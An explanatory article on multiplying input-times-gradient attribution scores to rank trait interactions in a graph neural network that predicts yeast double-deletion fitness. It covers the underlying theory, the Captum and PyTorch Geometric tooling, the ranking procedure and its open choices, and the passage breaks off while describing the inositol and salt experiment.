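# Reading pairwise interactions off a graph model with input-times-gradient scores

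## Graph models, importance scores and interactions

Researchers use product scores to rank pairs of inputs to a neural network trained on a graph. They give each input an importance score for a prediction, multiply the scores of the two inputs in each pair, and sort the pairs by the product. They treat the top pairs as guesses about which inputs act together. In *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026) did this for traits of yeast genes.

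### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. A graph neural network represents each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours, and each round is called message passing.

Take four nodes, A, B, C and D, with edges A–B, A–C and C–D, and starting values 1, 2, 4 and 6. Suppose each round adds to each node's value the average of its neighbours' values. A's neighbours are B and C, whose average is 3, so A goes from 1 to 4. B becomes 2 + 1 = 3, C becomes 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, and D becomes 6 + 4 = 10. A's value doesn't depend on D yet, because no edge joins them. In the next round, D affects A through C. A becomes 4 + (3 + 7.5)/2 = 9.25, and 1.5 of that comes from D's original 6. After k rounds, a node's value depends only on nodes up to k steps away.

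Real networks use a list of numbers for each node instead of a single value, and they have learned weights. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced a common design called GraphSAGE in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. In each round, GraphSAGE combines the neighbours' lists into one, for example by taking the average or largest value in each position. It appends the result to the node's own list, multiplies this longer list by the learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The list from the last round is the node's embedding. Two rounds were enough for good performance in their experiments.

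A knowledge graph is a graph whose edges are typed facts, each a triple of subject, predicate and object. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Mikhail Baryshnikov, "educated at", Vaganova Academy; a biological graph might hold gene X, "has phenotype", heat sensitivity. Plain averaging ignores the edge type, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues use a separate table of weights for each type and direction of edge. This lets "educated at" and "lived in" change a person's embedding in different ways, but the model grows with the number of edge types and easily overfits the rare ones.

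To predict something about a pair of nodes, the model has to combine their two embeddings. Schlichtkrull and colleagues score a possible fact by multiplying the embeddings position by position, weighting each product by a number learned for that type of edge, and adding up. With embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 0.5) and weights 1 and 2, the score is 1·3·1 + 2·0.5·2 = 5. If the target is a measured quantity, such as how well a cell grows without two of its genes, a further small network can turn the combined list into a prediction. Kronström and colleagues tried four ways of combining:

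- the position-by-position product, which worked best;
- a product with learned weights mixed in;
- the overlap of two boxes that the embeddings define;
- the two lists laid end to end.

Only the end-to-end version can give a different answer when the two genes swap places.

### Gradients and attributions

In the four-node example, raising D's starting value from 6 to 7 raises A's value after two rounds from 9.25 to 9.5. A gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in the input, for a very small change. Because the rule in this example is linear, the gradient of A's final value with respect to D is 0.25 wherever one starts. The gradient of a nonlinear function varies. For example, the gradient of x² is 6 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. A gradient therefore describes a model's behaviour near one input and may be a poor guide to its behaviour further away. Gradients also take little computation.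 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a backward pass through a trained network yields them without any change to the network.

An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to one prediction. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) mention a model that predicts bike rentals from the weather. The attribution for wind speed is how many rentals the day's wind added or took away. They also imagine a doctor who wants to know which entries in a patient's profile raised the patient's predicted risk of Alzheimer's disease above the standard patient's.

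Researchers agree on how to compute importance scores for a linear model. Each input's score is its coefficient times its difference from a baseline, the reference input that stands for a feature being absent or ordinary. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the actual prediction and the baseline prediction. For other models, nobody has a uniquely right answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having as many unknown scores as inputs but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of scores add up correctly. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring properties that a good attribution ought to have, and different methods satisfy different ones. Input-times-gradient, which multiplies an input's value by its gradient, is among the simplest methods.

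An attribution is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's prediction depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The worst case they describe is a judge accepting a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can directly observe how a model makes its predictions. Researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validation as an open problem.

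Faithfulness to the model differs from truth about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They explained it with two versions of Shapley values, an attribution that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features could become known. One version gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it, while the other gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

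Which version is better depends on the user. Someone who was refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, but a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The version that spreads credit to correlated genes recovered more of those 40 genes.

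An attribution can describe a model faithfully and still be false of biology if the model is bad. An unfaithful attribution can also happen to point at something real, so an experiment that confirms the guess doesn't show that the attribution described the model.

### Measuring an interaction

Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define it this way, and the definition turns directly into arithmetic. Let a and b each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let f(a,b) be the prediction. With b present, adding a changes the prediction by f(1,1) - f(0,1). With b absent, it changes it by f(1,0) - f(0,0). The interaction is the first change minus the second:

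f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Swapping a and b does not change this four-way difference. It is zero exactly when the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

| f(a,b) | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Four-way difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a + 3b | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the larger of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |

In 2a + 3b, adding a raises the output by 2 whatever b is. In ab, neither input has any effect without the other. In the last row, the inputs are redundant because either one is enough, so the second adds nothing once the first is present, and the interaction is negative.

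For continuous inputs, the small-change version of the four-way difference is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂a∂b, which measures how fast the gradient with respect to a changes as b changes. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) derives it by treating the four predictions as the corners of a rectangle, dividing the four-way difference by the lengths of the two sides, and letting both sides shrink toward zero. The derivative is 0 for 2a + 3b and 1 for ab, in agreement with the table.

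The agreement does not always hold. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that such networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero and methods based on those derivatives find no interactions. For example, ReLU(a + b - 1) has the same values as ab at the four corners, so its four-way difference is 1, but its mixed derivative is 0 everywhere except on the line a + b = 1, where it is undefined. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before they differentiate.

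The four-way difference also has a weakness, because someone must decide what "absent" means. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) replaces an absent feature with a stand-in, such as an embedding of zeros or the feature's average over the training data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) draws replacement values from rows of the training data and averages the results.

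The choice matters more on a graph, because a neighbour can be removed in two ways. Setting its value to zero keeps it in the average, while deleting its edge takes it out. In A's first round, where B = 2 and C = 4 bring A to 4, the two methods give different interactions for the same network and inputs. With zeroing, A is 2 with B alone, 3 with C alone and 1 with neither, so the interaction is 4 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 0. With deletion, those values are 3, 5 and 1, so the interaction is 4 - 3 - 5 + 1 = -3.

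Whether two inputs interact can also depend on the values of the other inputs. If f = abc, then a and b interact when c is 1 but not when c is 0, so an interaction is defined for a pair of inputs at given values of the others.

### What "these two traits interact" can mean

Sometimes people mean only that the traits occur together. Cold days may tend to be windy, and genes with one phenotype may tend to have another. Counting is enough to establish this fact about the data.

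People sometimes say that two traits interact when they mean that both matter to the prediction. Both traits matter in 2a + 3b, but they don't interact. Similarly, suppose a bike-rental company loses 50 customers a day to wind and 50 to cold. A forecast should account for both, but if the company loses exactly 100 customers on a cold and windy day, there is no interaction.

The remaining meaning is that the effect of one input depends on the other, for example when wind puts off more riders in cold weather. Only this meaning fits the four-way difference definition of an interaction, and Butler and colleagues carefully distinguish it from correlation between the inputs. Writers can easily shift from one meaning to another. In a single sentence of their abstract, Kronström and colleagues move from "co-occurring relations" that are important for the predictions to hypotheses about "interacting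 traits".

Vocabulary makes this worse in some fields. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) studies a graph model of plants and pollinators in which an "interaction" is an edge, recording that an insect visited a plant. It uses "interactive effect" when, say, a type of land use affects one plant's links differently from another's.

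When traits occur together, the model can also learn an interaction between them that does not exist in the world. Suppose a and b are always equal in the training data. Then f = a and f = ab make identical predictions on every training example, but only the second contains an interaction, which has size 1. Training may produce either. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial ones when its inputs are strongly correlated. A perfectly faithful measurement would include them because they are in the model.

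### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether multiplying two single-input attributions identifies pairs in which the effect of one input depends on the other. Those who use the product defend it as a quick screen for choosing hypotheses to test by experiment. Critics hold that the underlying scores are unreliable, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates their central argument that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomized. Defenders of the scores reply that these randomization tests overstate the fault, because a test's design can make scores look insensitive to the weights. Janizek and colleagues argue that scores for single inputs do not show how inputs act together, so finding interactions requires measuring pairs jointly.

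## How input-times-gradient scores are computed

For a prediction f(x), the input-times-gradient score of input x_i is

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The score multiplies the input's actual value by the gradient of the prediction at that value. It is negative when a positive input pushes the prediction down.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) arrived at this score while proposing DeepLIFT in *Not Just a Black Box*. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Earlier work had explained image classifiers with the size of the gradient alone, and they noticed that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave much better pictures. They then used the product as a baseline for DeepLIFT. In one test, a network had to separate DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of the two. DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns,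 while input-times-gradient missed GATA. Input-times-gradient therefore failed on an interaction, since neither pattern is enough without the other in this task.

### When the scores are exact

In the four-node example, A's value after two rounds is 1.75A + B + C + 0.25D. With starting values 1, 2, 4 and 6, the scores are 1.75, 2, 4 and 1.5, and they add up to A's final value of 9.25. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by exactly its score. The same is true of every linear model, except that the scores don't include any constant term.

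For a nonlinear model, the score is a first-order estimate of the same quantity:

f(x) - f(x with x_i set to 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between x_i and zero. For x² at x = 3, the score is 3 · 6 = 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 9. The score also depends on where an input's zero lies, which critics have cited as a flaw.

The estimate's accuracy in practice depends on the network. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set random subsets of inputs to zero, using 100 subsets of each size, and correlated the change in output with the sum of each subset's scores. On a shallow sentiment classifier that behaved almost linearly, every method they tried gave the same, nearly perfect correlation. On a small digit classifier, input-times-gradient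 matched the effect of removing single pixels better than the other gradient methods did. On Inception V3, a large image network, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that none of these methods can match the removal effects for subsets of every size unless the model behaves linearly. They explain that one number per input is not enough to represent nonlinear interactions.

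In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its sums), the scores sum exactly to the output, even though the network is not linear overall. At a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. With that pattern held fixed, the network is a linear function with no constant term, and its coefficients are the gradients. The same holds for graph networks that average over neighbours, because averaging is linear, and for those that take the largest neighbour value, although every other neighbour then gets a gradient of zero.

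Individual scores can be wrong even when their sum is correct. For example, ReLU(a - b) at a = 3 and b = 1 outputs 2, and the scores are 3 for a and -1 for b, which sum to 2. But setting a to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU outputs zero once a falls to 1.

Biases can prevent the scores from summing to the model's output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit, ReLU(x - 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 but the score is 10.1, because the score leaves out the bias of -10. Increasing the input by 0.2 therefore raises the score by 10.1 and the output by only 0.1.

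Multiplication also stops the scores from summing to the output, which matters for graph models that predict something about a pair of nodes by multiplying their embeddings. For the product ab at a = b = 1, each input's score is 1, so the scores sum to 2 while the output is 1. More generally, if both embeddings come from ReLU layers without biases and the prediction is a weighted sum of their products, the scores sum to twice the prediction.

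### Methods that give the same scores

Two other well-known methods, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule, give the same scores as input-times-gradient on ReLU networks without biases. ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the output backward layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's weighted contribution to the next layer. The ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the output and the output at a baseline.

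Ancona and colleagues rewrote both methods as gradient computations that replace the derivative at each nonlinearity with a different number. For ε-LRP, that number is the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the derivative. So ε-LRP equals input-times-gradient whenever ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, as Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown in 2016.

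For DeepLIFT, the replacement is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. If the baseline is zero and there are no biases, every unit is zero on the baseline input, so the two ratios are equal and all three methods agree. Otherwise the methods can differ a lot, as in the ReLU(x - 10) example, where DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

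### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input network to show the best-known failure of gradient scores:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, so the score is 0. This failure to credit the network's only input for the output it produced is called saturation.

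The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues has a version with two inputs, 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b). At a = b = 1, both gradients are zero, so both scores are too. Removing either input alone also leaves the output unchanged, because the other keeps it at 1. The inputs are redundant and their four-way difference is -1, so a product score of 0 misses a real interaction.

Integrated gradients repairs the zero scores by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

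(x_i - x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x - x′))/∂x_i dα

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts (2022) ran this example and got 0 from input-times-gradient and 1 from integrated gradients. In the two-input version, each input gets 0.5.

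The scores from integrated gradients always sum to f(x) - f(x′), a property called completeness. They take more computation than input-times-gradient scores, which need only one gradient. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of f(x) - f(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. On ReLU networks without biases, the two methods give the same scores if the baseline is zero. Scaling all the inputs by the same positive number doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path.

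DeepLIFT is often a cheap substitute. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that its Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. But Ancona and colleagues found that the substitute fails when a network multiplies its inputs together, and they illustrate this with ReLU(a - 1) · ReLU(b). At a = 2 and b = 1 the output is 1, and with a baseline of zero the three methods give:

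| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input-times-gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Only integrated gradients divides up the actual output, but it still doesn't show which inputs work together. If the output is min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3, it attributes all of it to a and none to b, even though raising a from zero would do nothing if b were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs.

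### Captum's InputXGradient

Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods for models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced it in *Captum* (2021). The current release is 0.9.0. Its input-times-gradient class is called InputXGradient, and the published source code for the class is short.

The user creates the object by passing in the model's forward function, which turns inputs into predictions. The user then calls a method named `attribute` with up to three arguments:

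- `inputs` holds the tensors (arrays of numbers) to score. Their first dimension counts examples.
- `target` picks out which output to explain, such as one class among ten. A model with a single output per example needs no target.
- `additional_forward_args` holds anything else the model needs in order to run. Captum computes no scores for these.

The method turns on gradient tracking for the inputs, computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each input, and multiplies the two element by element (`input * gradient`). The scores have the same shape as the input and can be positive or negative, because the code doesn't sum them or take absolute values. It has no baseline argument, so it always compares the input with zero. It also returns no measure of error, whereas Captum's integrated gradients can report how far the sum of the scores is from the correct total.

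Captum's documentation describes the class as "a baseline approach for computing the attribution". Here "baseline" means a simple method to compare better ones against. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* justifies the method by the linear case, where an input times its coefficient is the input's total contribution to the output.

In a walk-through of integrated gradients, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* says that a score of zero means the feature made no contribution. Applying that rule to InputXGradient gives the wrong answer for every saturated input.

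Captum also distinguishes "local" from "global" attribution. A local attribution is the gradient by itself, and a global attribution is the gradient multiplied by the input. Both describe a single prediction, so even a global attribution does not describe the model as a whole. The terms come from Ancona and colleagues, whose example predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the global attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

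Captum's InputXGradient always multiplies the gradient by the input. The hidden-layer version, LayerGradientXActivation, multiplies the gradient by the layer's activation unless `multiply_by_inputs` is set to `False`. Researchers who defend gradient scores have run experiments without this multiplication. LayerGradientXActivation is the method to use when the node embeddings are a table of learned weights inside the model, because InputXGradient can score only the model's inputs.

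### PyTorch Geometric's bridge to Captum

PyTorch Geometric (PyG) is a library for building graph neural networks in PyTorch. Its CaptumExplainer class connects graph models to Captum. According to *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer*, the class supports six of Captum's methods, including InputXGradient and integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT. The newest PyG version is 2.8, and the release notes list no change to the explainers since 2.7.

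Captum expects arrays of numbers whose first dimension counts examples, but a graph model takes a table of node features and a list of edges. The bridge wraps the model so that Captum treats the whole graph as one example. The user chooses what to score by setting a mask type, and PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum* defines three:

| Mask type | What Captum scores | What comes back |
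| --- | --- | --- |
| `node` | the table of node features | one score per node and coordinate |
| `edge` | a list of ones, one for each edge | one score per edge |
| `node_and_edge` | both | both |

The list of ones gives each edge a value to differentiate with respect to, since an edge has none of its own. The model multiplies the message along each edge by that edge's entry, and multiplying by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. The gradient with respect to an entry measures how the prediction responds when the message gets slightly stronger or weaker. Since the input is 1, input-times-gradient for an edge equals the gradient, and the local and global attributions are the same.

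An edge score estimates the effect of zeroing the edge's message, not of deleting the edge. In the first round of the four-node example, the edge from B to A scores 1 because zeroing B's message would lower A's new value from 4 to 3. Deleting the edge would instead raise A's new value to 5, so the prediction would go up even though the edge's score is positive.

For a knowledge graph, PyG keeps a separate table or list for each type of node and edge. The bridge makes a separate list of ones for each edge type and returns the scores grouped by type, so a user can look at the "has phenotype" edges on their own. Debian's copy of PyG includes an example script, *captum_explainer_hetero_link.py*, that is close to the pair predictions in the yeast study. It sets up CaptumExplainer for a GraphSAGE-style model that predicts something about a user and a movie together, using a graph of users and movies.

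The type of prediction also affects the scores. For a regression model, such as one that predicts growth, the bridge passes no target and Captum differentiates the output directly. For a yes-or-no classifier, the bridge requires a model that returns probabilities. If the probability p comes from a sigmoid, the usual function for converting a number to one between 0 and 1, every gradient contains the factor p(1 - p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This doesn't change how the inputs rank within one prediction, but adding up scores over many predictions gives the confident ones very little weight. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this in 2016 by differentiating the number that goes into the final nonlinearity.

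### From coordinates to one score per node

The only node mask setting CaptumExplainer accepts scores every coordinate separately, so a node with a 64-number embedding gets 64 scores. If the features are one-hot (a single 1 among zeros, marking which node or category it is), only one of the scores can be nonzero and there is nothing to combine. With learned embeddings, the user has to choose a rule for combining the scores, because neither library has a default.

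Three common rules for combining a node's scores into one number are to add them up, to add up their absolute values, and to take their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose node P has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (2, -3), so its scores are (4, -3). Two other nodes, Q and R, have scores (3, 3) and (5.5, 0).

| Rule | P | Q | R | Order | Pair with the largest product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
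| Sum | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | Q, R, P | Q and R |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | P, Q, R | P and Q |
| Norm | 5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | R, P, Q | P and R |

Each rule puts a different node first and a different pair at the top.

The plain sum has the clearest meaning because it is a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the node's whole embedding is set to zero. It also preserves the total in the cases where the scores sum to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues summed over the three colour channels to score each pixel, and Potts sums over embedding coordinates to score each word. The drawback is that positive and negative scores can cancel. P's coordinates matter a good deal individually, but their scores have opposite signs and sum to 1.

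The other two rules avoid cancellation, but they discard the sign and depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a node has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (1, -1). Its scores are (1, -1), with a sum of 0, an absolute sum of 2 and a norm of about 1.4. If we rotate the embedding by 45 degrees and rotate the next layer's weights to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the embedding becomes (√2, 0), the gradient becomes (0, -√2), and both scores are 0. The sum is unchanged, while the absolute sum and the norm fall to 0. Embedding coordinates usually have no meaning of their own, so a ranking that changes when they rotate partly reflects the axes that training happened to produce.

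## The case for multiplying scores, from a study of yeast

A laboratory can test only a few of the millions of pairs of an organism's traits, so biologists need a way to choose which pairs to test. If the attributions describe the model badly, the biologist may waste an experiment, but the experiment still shows whether the hypothesis is true. This is the best argument for product scores, and it holds despite many of the faults of input-times-gradient.

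In *Ontology-based box embeddings and knowledge graphs for predicting phenotypic traits* (2025), Kronström, Brunnsåker and colleagues ranked pairs of yeast traits and tested one of the pairs. The 2026 article by Kronström and colleagues extends that paper with a more accurate model and presents the ranking procedure as an algorithm.

### Predicting growth from a graph of facts

In 2016 Michael Costanzo and co-workers published measurements of how well yeast grows after losing two genes. A strain's fitness is its growth relative to that of cells with no genes missing. Kronström and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict a strain's fitness from known facts about its two missing genes. They used the measurements made under standard conditions at 30°C, which cover 10,085,183 pairs of genes.

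Most of the facts come from the Saccharomyces Genome Database, which collects published findings on yeast genes. They cover what a gene does, where in the cell its product works, which other genes it regulates and which phenotypes it has. A phenotype that involves a chemical produces two edges. For example, the gene YBL030C has one edge to the phenotype "decreased use of lactate as a carbon source" and another directly to lactate. The direct edges improved the predictions, but they also let the model get the same fact from two edges, so an attribution can split the credit between them.

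The database also records which genes interact, often based on the same growth measurements. Kronström and colleagues removed those records so that the graph would not contain the answers. They also dropped edge types with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left 72 types.

Each node starts as a box in 5 to 10 dimensions. Before the network is trained, the boxes are fitted so that the box of a narrow category, such as a particular sugar, tends to lie inside the box of a broader one. Two rounds of GraphSAGE then produce an embedding of 128 numbers for each gene, using separate weights for each edge type and taking the largest neighbour value instead of the average. To predict fitness, the network multiplies the two genes' embeddings position by position and passes the 128 products through a layer of 64 units. The effect of one gene's embedding therefore depends on the other's, which gives multiplying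 scores some intuitive appeal.

The yeast study compared the network with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table gives R², the share of the variation in fitness that each model explained.

| Model | Mean R² |
| --- | --- |
| LightGBM on general-purpose graph embeddings | 0.191 |
| LightGBM on 2,680 phenotype features | 0.211 |
| Graph network without boxes | 0.348 |
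| Graph network with boxes | 0.360 |
| Graph network with boxes and ontology loss | 0.377 |

During training, the ontology loss penalizes embeddings that break the hierarchy of categories. All these figures come from strains whose two missing genes were both absent from the training data, so the models could not score well by memorizing individual genes. The network also did well on 15,095 strains with three missing genes, where R² was 0.380 with boxes alone and 0.415 with both boxes and the ontology loss. But the individual genes in that test had appeared in training.

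These results are a good reason to look inside the network, because it found something in the graph that the decision trees missed. They don't show that it learned interactions, since the separate effects of the deletions may account for most of its accuracy. Kronström and colleagues say that fitness depends heavily on the traits of individual genes. They also found that the network overestimates the fitness of the sickest strains. This error is worrying because two deletions that do far more harm together than apart leave a very sick strain.

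### The ranking procedure

The procedure starts with a trained model, an attribution method and an empty table of totals. It then works through the deleted pairs of genes:

1. Compute attributions for the model's prediction, and keep the scores of the facts attached to each of the two genes.
2. Multiply every score on one gene by every score on the other.
3. Add each product to the running total for that pair of facts.
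4. Move to the next pair of genes.

The pairs of facts with the largest totals come first in the final list. For example, suppose that in one strain, one deleted gene has scores of 0.3 for inositol use and -0.1 for heat sensitivity, and the other has 0.2 for salt resistance and 0.4 for resistance to the drug bleomycin. In a second strain, one gene has a score of -0.2 for inositol use and the other has -0.4 for salt resistance.

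| Pair of facts | First strain | Second strain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inositol use and salt resistance | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Inositol use and bleomycin resistance | 0.12 | none | 0.12 |
| Heat sensitivity and salt resistance | -0.02 | none | -0.02 |
| Heat sensitivity and bleomycin resistance | -0.04 | none | -0.04 |

Inositol and salt come first because they appear in both strains, although inositol and bleomycin have the largest single product.

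Kronström and colleagues computed the attributions with Captum's input-times-gradient, but the procedure works with any attribution method. In a 2025 draft of the article, Kronström, Gower and colleagues say the scores came from the network that had boxes but no ontology loss and reached an R² of 0.360. There they interpret each total as the impact on fitness of the interaction between the two traits, and in the published version they call each product an "interaction score". Neither version includes a derivation of this interpretation or a citation to an earlier study that multiplied attributions this way. Their only justification is that the fitness of a double deletion can itself be seen as arising from an interaction between the two genes.

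### How much work the product saves

Input-times-gradient needs one prediction and one backward pass for each pair of genes, or about 10 million of each for the whole dataset. The remaining steps only multiply and add numbers that are already available.

Measuring the four-way difference for every pair of facts takes many more predictions. If each gene has 30 facts attached, one strain needs one prediction with all the facts, 60 with one fact missing and 900 with one fact missing from each gene. That makes 961 predictions per strain and about 9.7 billion for the dataset.

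For this network, though, most of that work is avoidable. Silencing the message from a fact to one gene changes the other gene's embedding only if an edge joins the two genes directly. A programmer could therefore compute each gene's embedding once with all its facts and once with each fact silenced, and reuse the results in every strain. Only the small final network would need to run 9.7 billion times. Each run takes about 8,000 multiplications, so the total is about 80 trillion, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. Product scores take little computation, which is a weak reason to use them here but a good one for models that can't be split up like this.

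Ranking the pairs saves much more work in the laboratory. The graph has 3,949 categories of phenotype, which make 7.8 million pairs, and the one pair that Kronström and colleagues tested took up most of a 96-well plate for up to a day. Nobody could test them all, so even a ranking that modestly raised the hit rate would be useful.

### Choices that the article leaves open

The algorithm leaves out several choices that could change the ranking. Anyone reproducing the list would have to look up these choices in the code repository the article names, kg-box-emb.

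The article doesn't make clear whether or how the scores for a node's separate coordinates are combined into a single score. It describes scoring "all nodes connected to the genes", but its algorithm keeps a separate score for each combination of node and edge type, and the 2025 draft refers to edge importance. The scores seem more likely to belong to edges, in which case there is nothing to combine. If they belong to nodes, the article doesn't explain how to combine them.

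The treatment of signs is also unclear. As written, the algorithm multiplies the raw scores, so two facts that both lower the predicted fitness get the same positive product as two that both raise it. The sign of the product therefore doesn't show whether the combination is better or worse than the separate effects would suggest. Two facts with opposite signs get a negative product, so a pair with large positive products in some strains and large negative ones in others can have a total near zero. Taking absolute values before summing would rank such a pair near the top.

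Common traits have an advantage because the algorithm adds up products without dividing by the number of strains. A pair of facts that occurs in 10,000 strains with an average product of 0.0001 gets a total of 1. A pair that occurs in 10 strains with an average product of 0.01 gets only 0.1, although its average is a hundred times larger. This may be reasonable for choosing experiments, since a widespread effect is worth knowing about, but a high rank can reflect how many genes biologists have annotated with a trait.

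The published totals are surprisingly small for sums over millions of strains. The largest is 0.003471. If that pair occurred in 1,000 strains, its average product would be about 3.5 millionths. The individual scores may be tiny, positive and negative products may largely cancel, or the code may divide by something that the algorithm omits. If the products largely cancel, small changes to the model could reorder the list.

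### From the ranked list to one pair

Kronström and colleagues filtered the list to suit their laboratory. They kept pairs in which at least one fact concerned the use of nutrients, such as the uptake of a nutrient or the use of a nitrogen source. They published the ten highest pairs that passed the filter, of which these are the first six:

| Total | Fact about one gene | Fact about the other gene |
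| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003471 | Inositol use | Bleomycin resistance |
| 0.002002 | Decreased use of glutamate as a nitrogen source | Bleomycin resistance |
| 0.001985 | Inositol use | Salt resistance |
| 0.001705 | Decreased use of copper sulfate | Bleomycin resistance |
| 0.001679 | Decreased use of glutamate as a nitrogen source | Cell shape in salt |
| 0.001580 | Inositol use | Resistance to fenpropimorph, a fungicide |

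The researchers passed over the top two pairs because bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, posed safety and laboratory problems, and they tested the third. This choice was sensible, and they disclosed it, but the published ranks come after the filter, so the tested pair's rank among all pairs is unknown.

Bleomycin resistance is in five of the ten pairs and inositol use in four, and only two pairs contain neither. The list alone doesn't show whether these traits recur because they take part in many interactions or because their own scores are large, which would raise every product that includes them.

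The totals also fall gradually, from 0.002002 in second place to 0.001477 in tenth, and have no margins of error. Kronström and colleagues trained ten versions of each network for cross-validation, so they could easily have checked whether the order is stable by comparing the lists from different versions, but they report no such comparison.

### The inositol and salt experiment

Inositol is a compound that yeast uses to build cell membranes. Salt draws water out of cells, so a cell with a sturdier membrane might cope better with salt. To control the supply of inositol, Kronström and colleagues used a mutant that lacks the gene *INO1*, so it can't make its own inositol and has to take it from the growth medium.

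The researchers grew the mutant with 0.01, 0.05 or 0.25 millimolar inositol, which they call low, medium and high. They combined each dose with no salt, 0.3 molar salt or 0.6 molar salt. A tenth group got neither inositol nor salt. Each group had 6 to 8 repeats. A robotic laboratory called Eve shook the plate and measured cell density every 20 minutes for up to 24 hours. The researchers summarised each growth curve by the area under it.

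They then fitted a regression with a separate effect for each dose of inositol, each dose of salt and each combination. Adding up the published coefficients gives the average growth in each group, in thousands of units of area:

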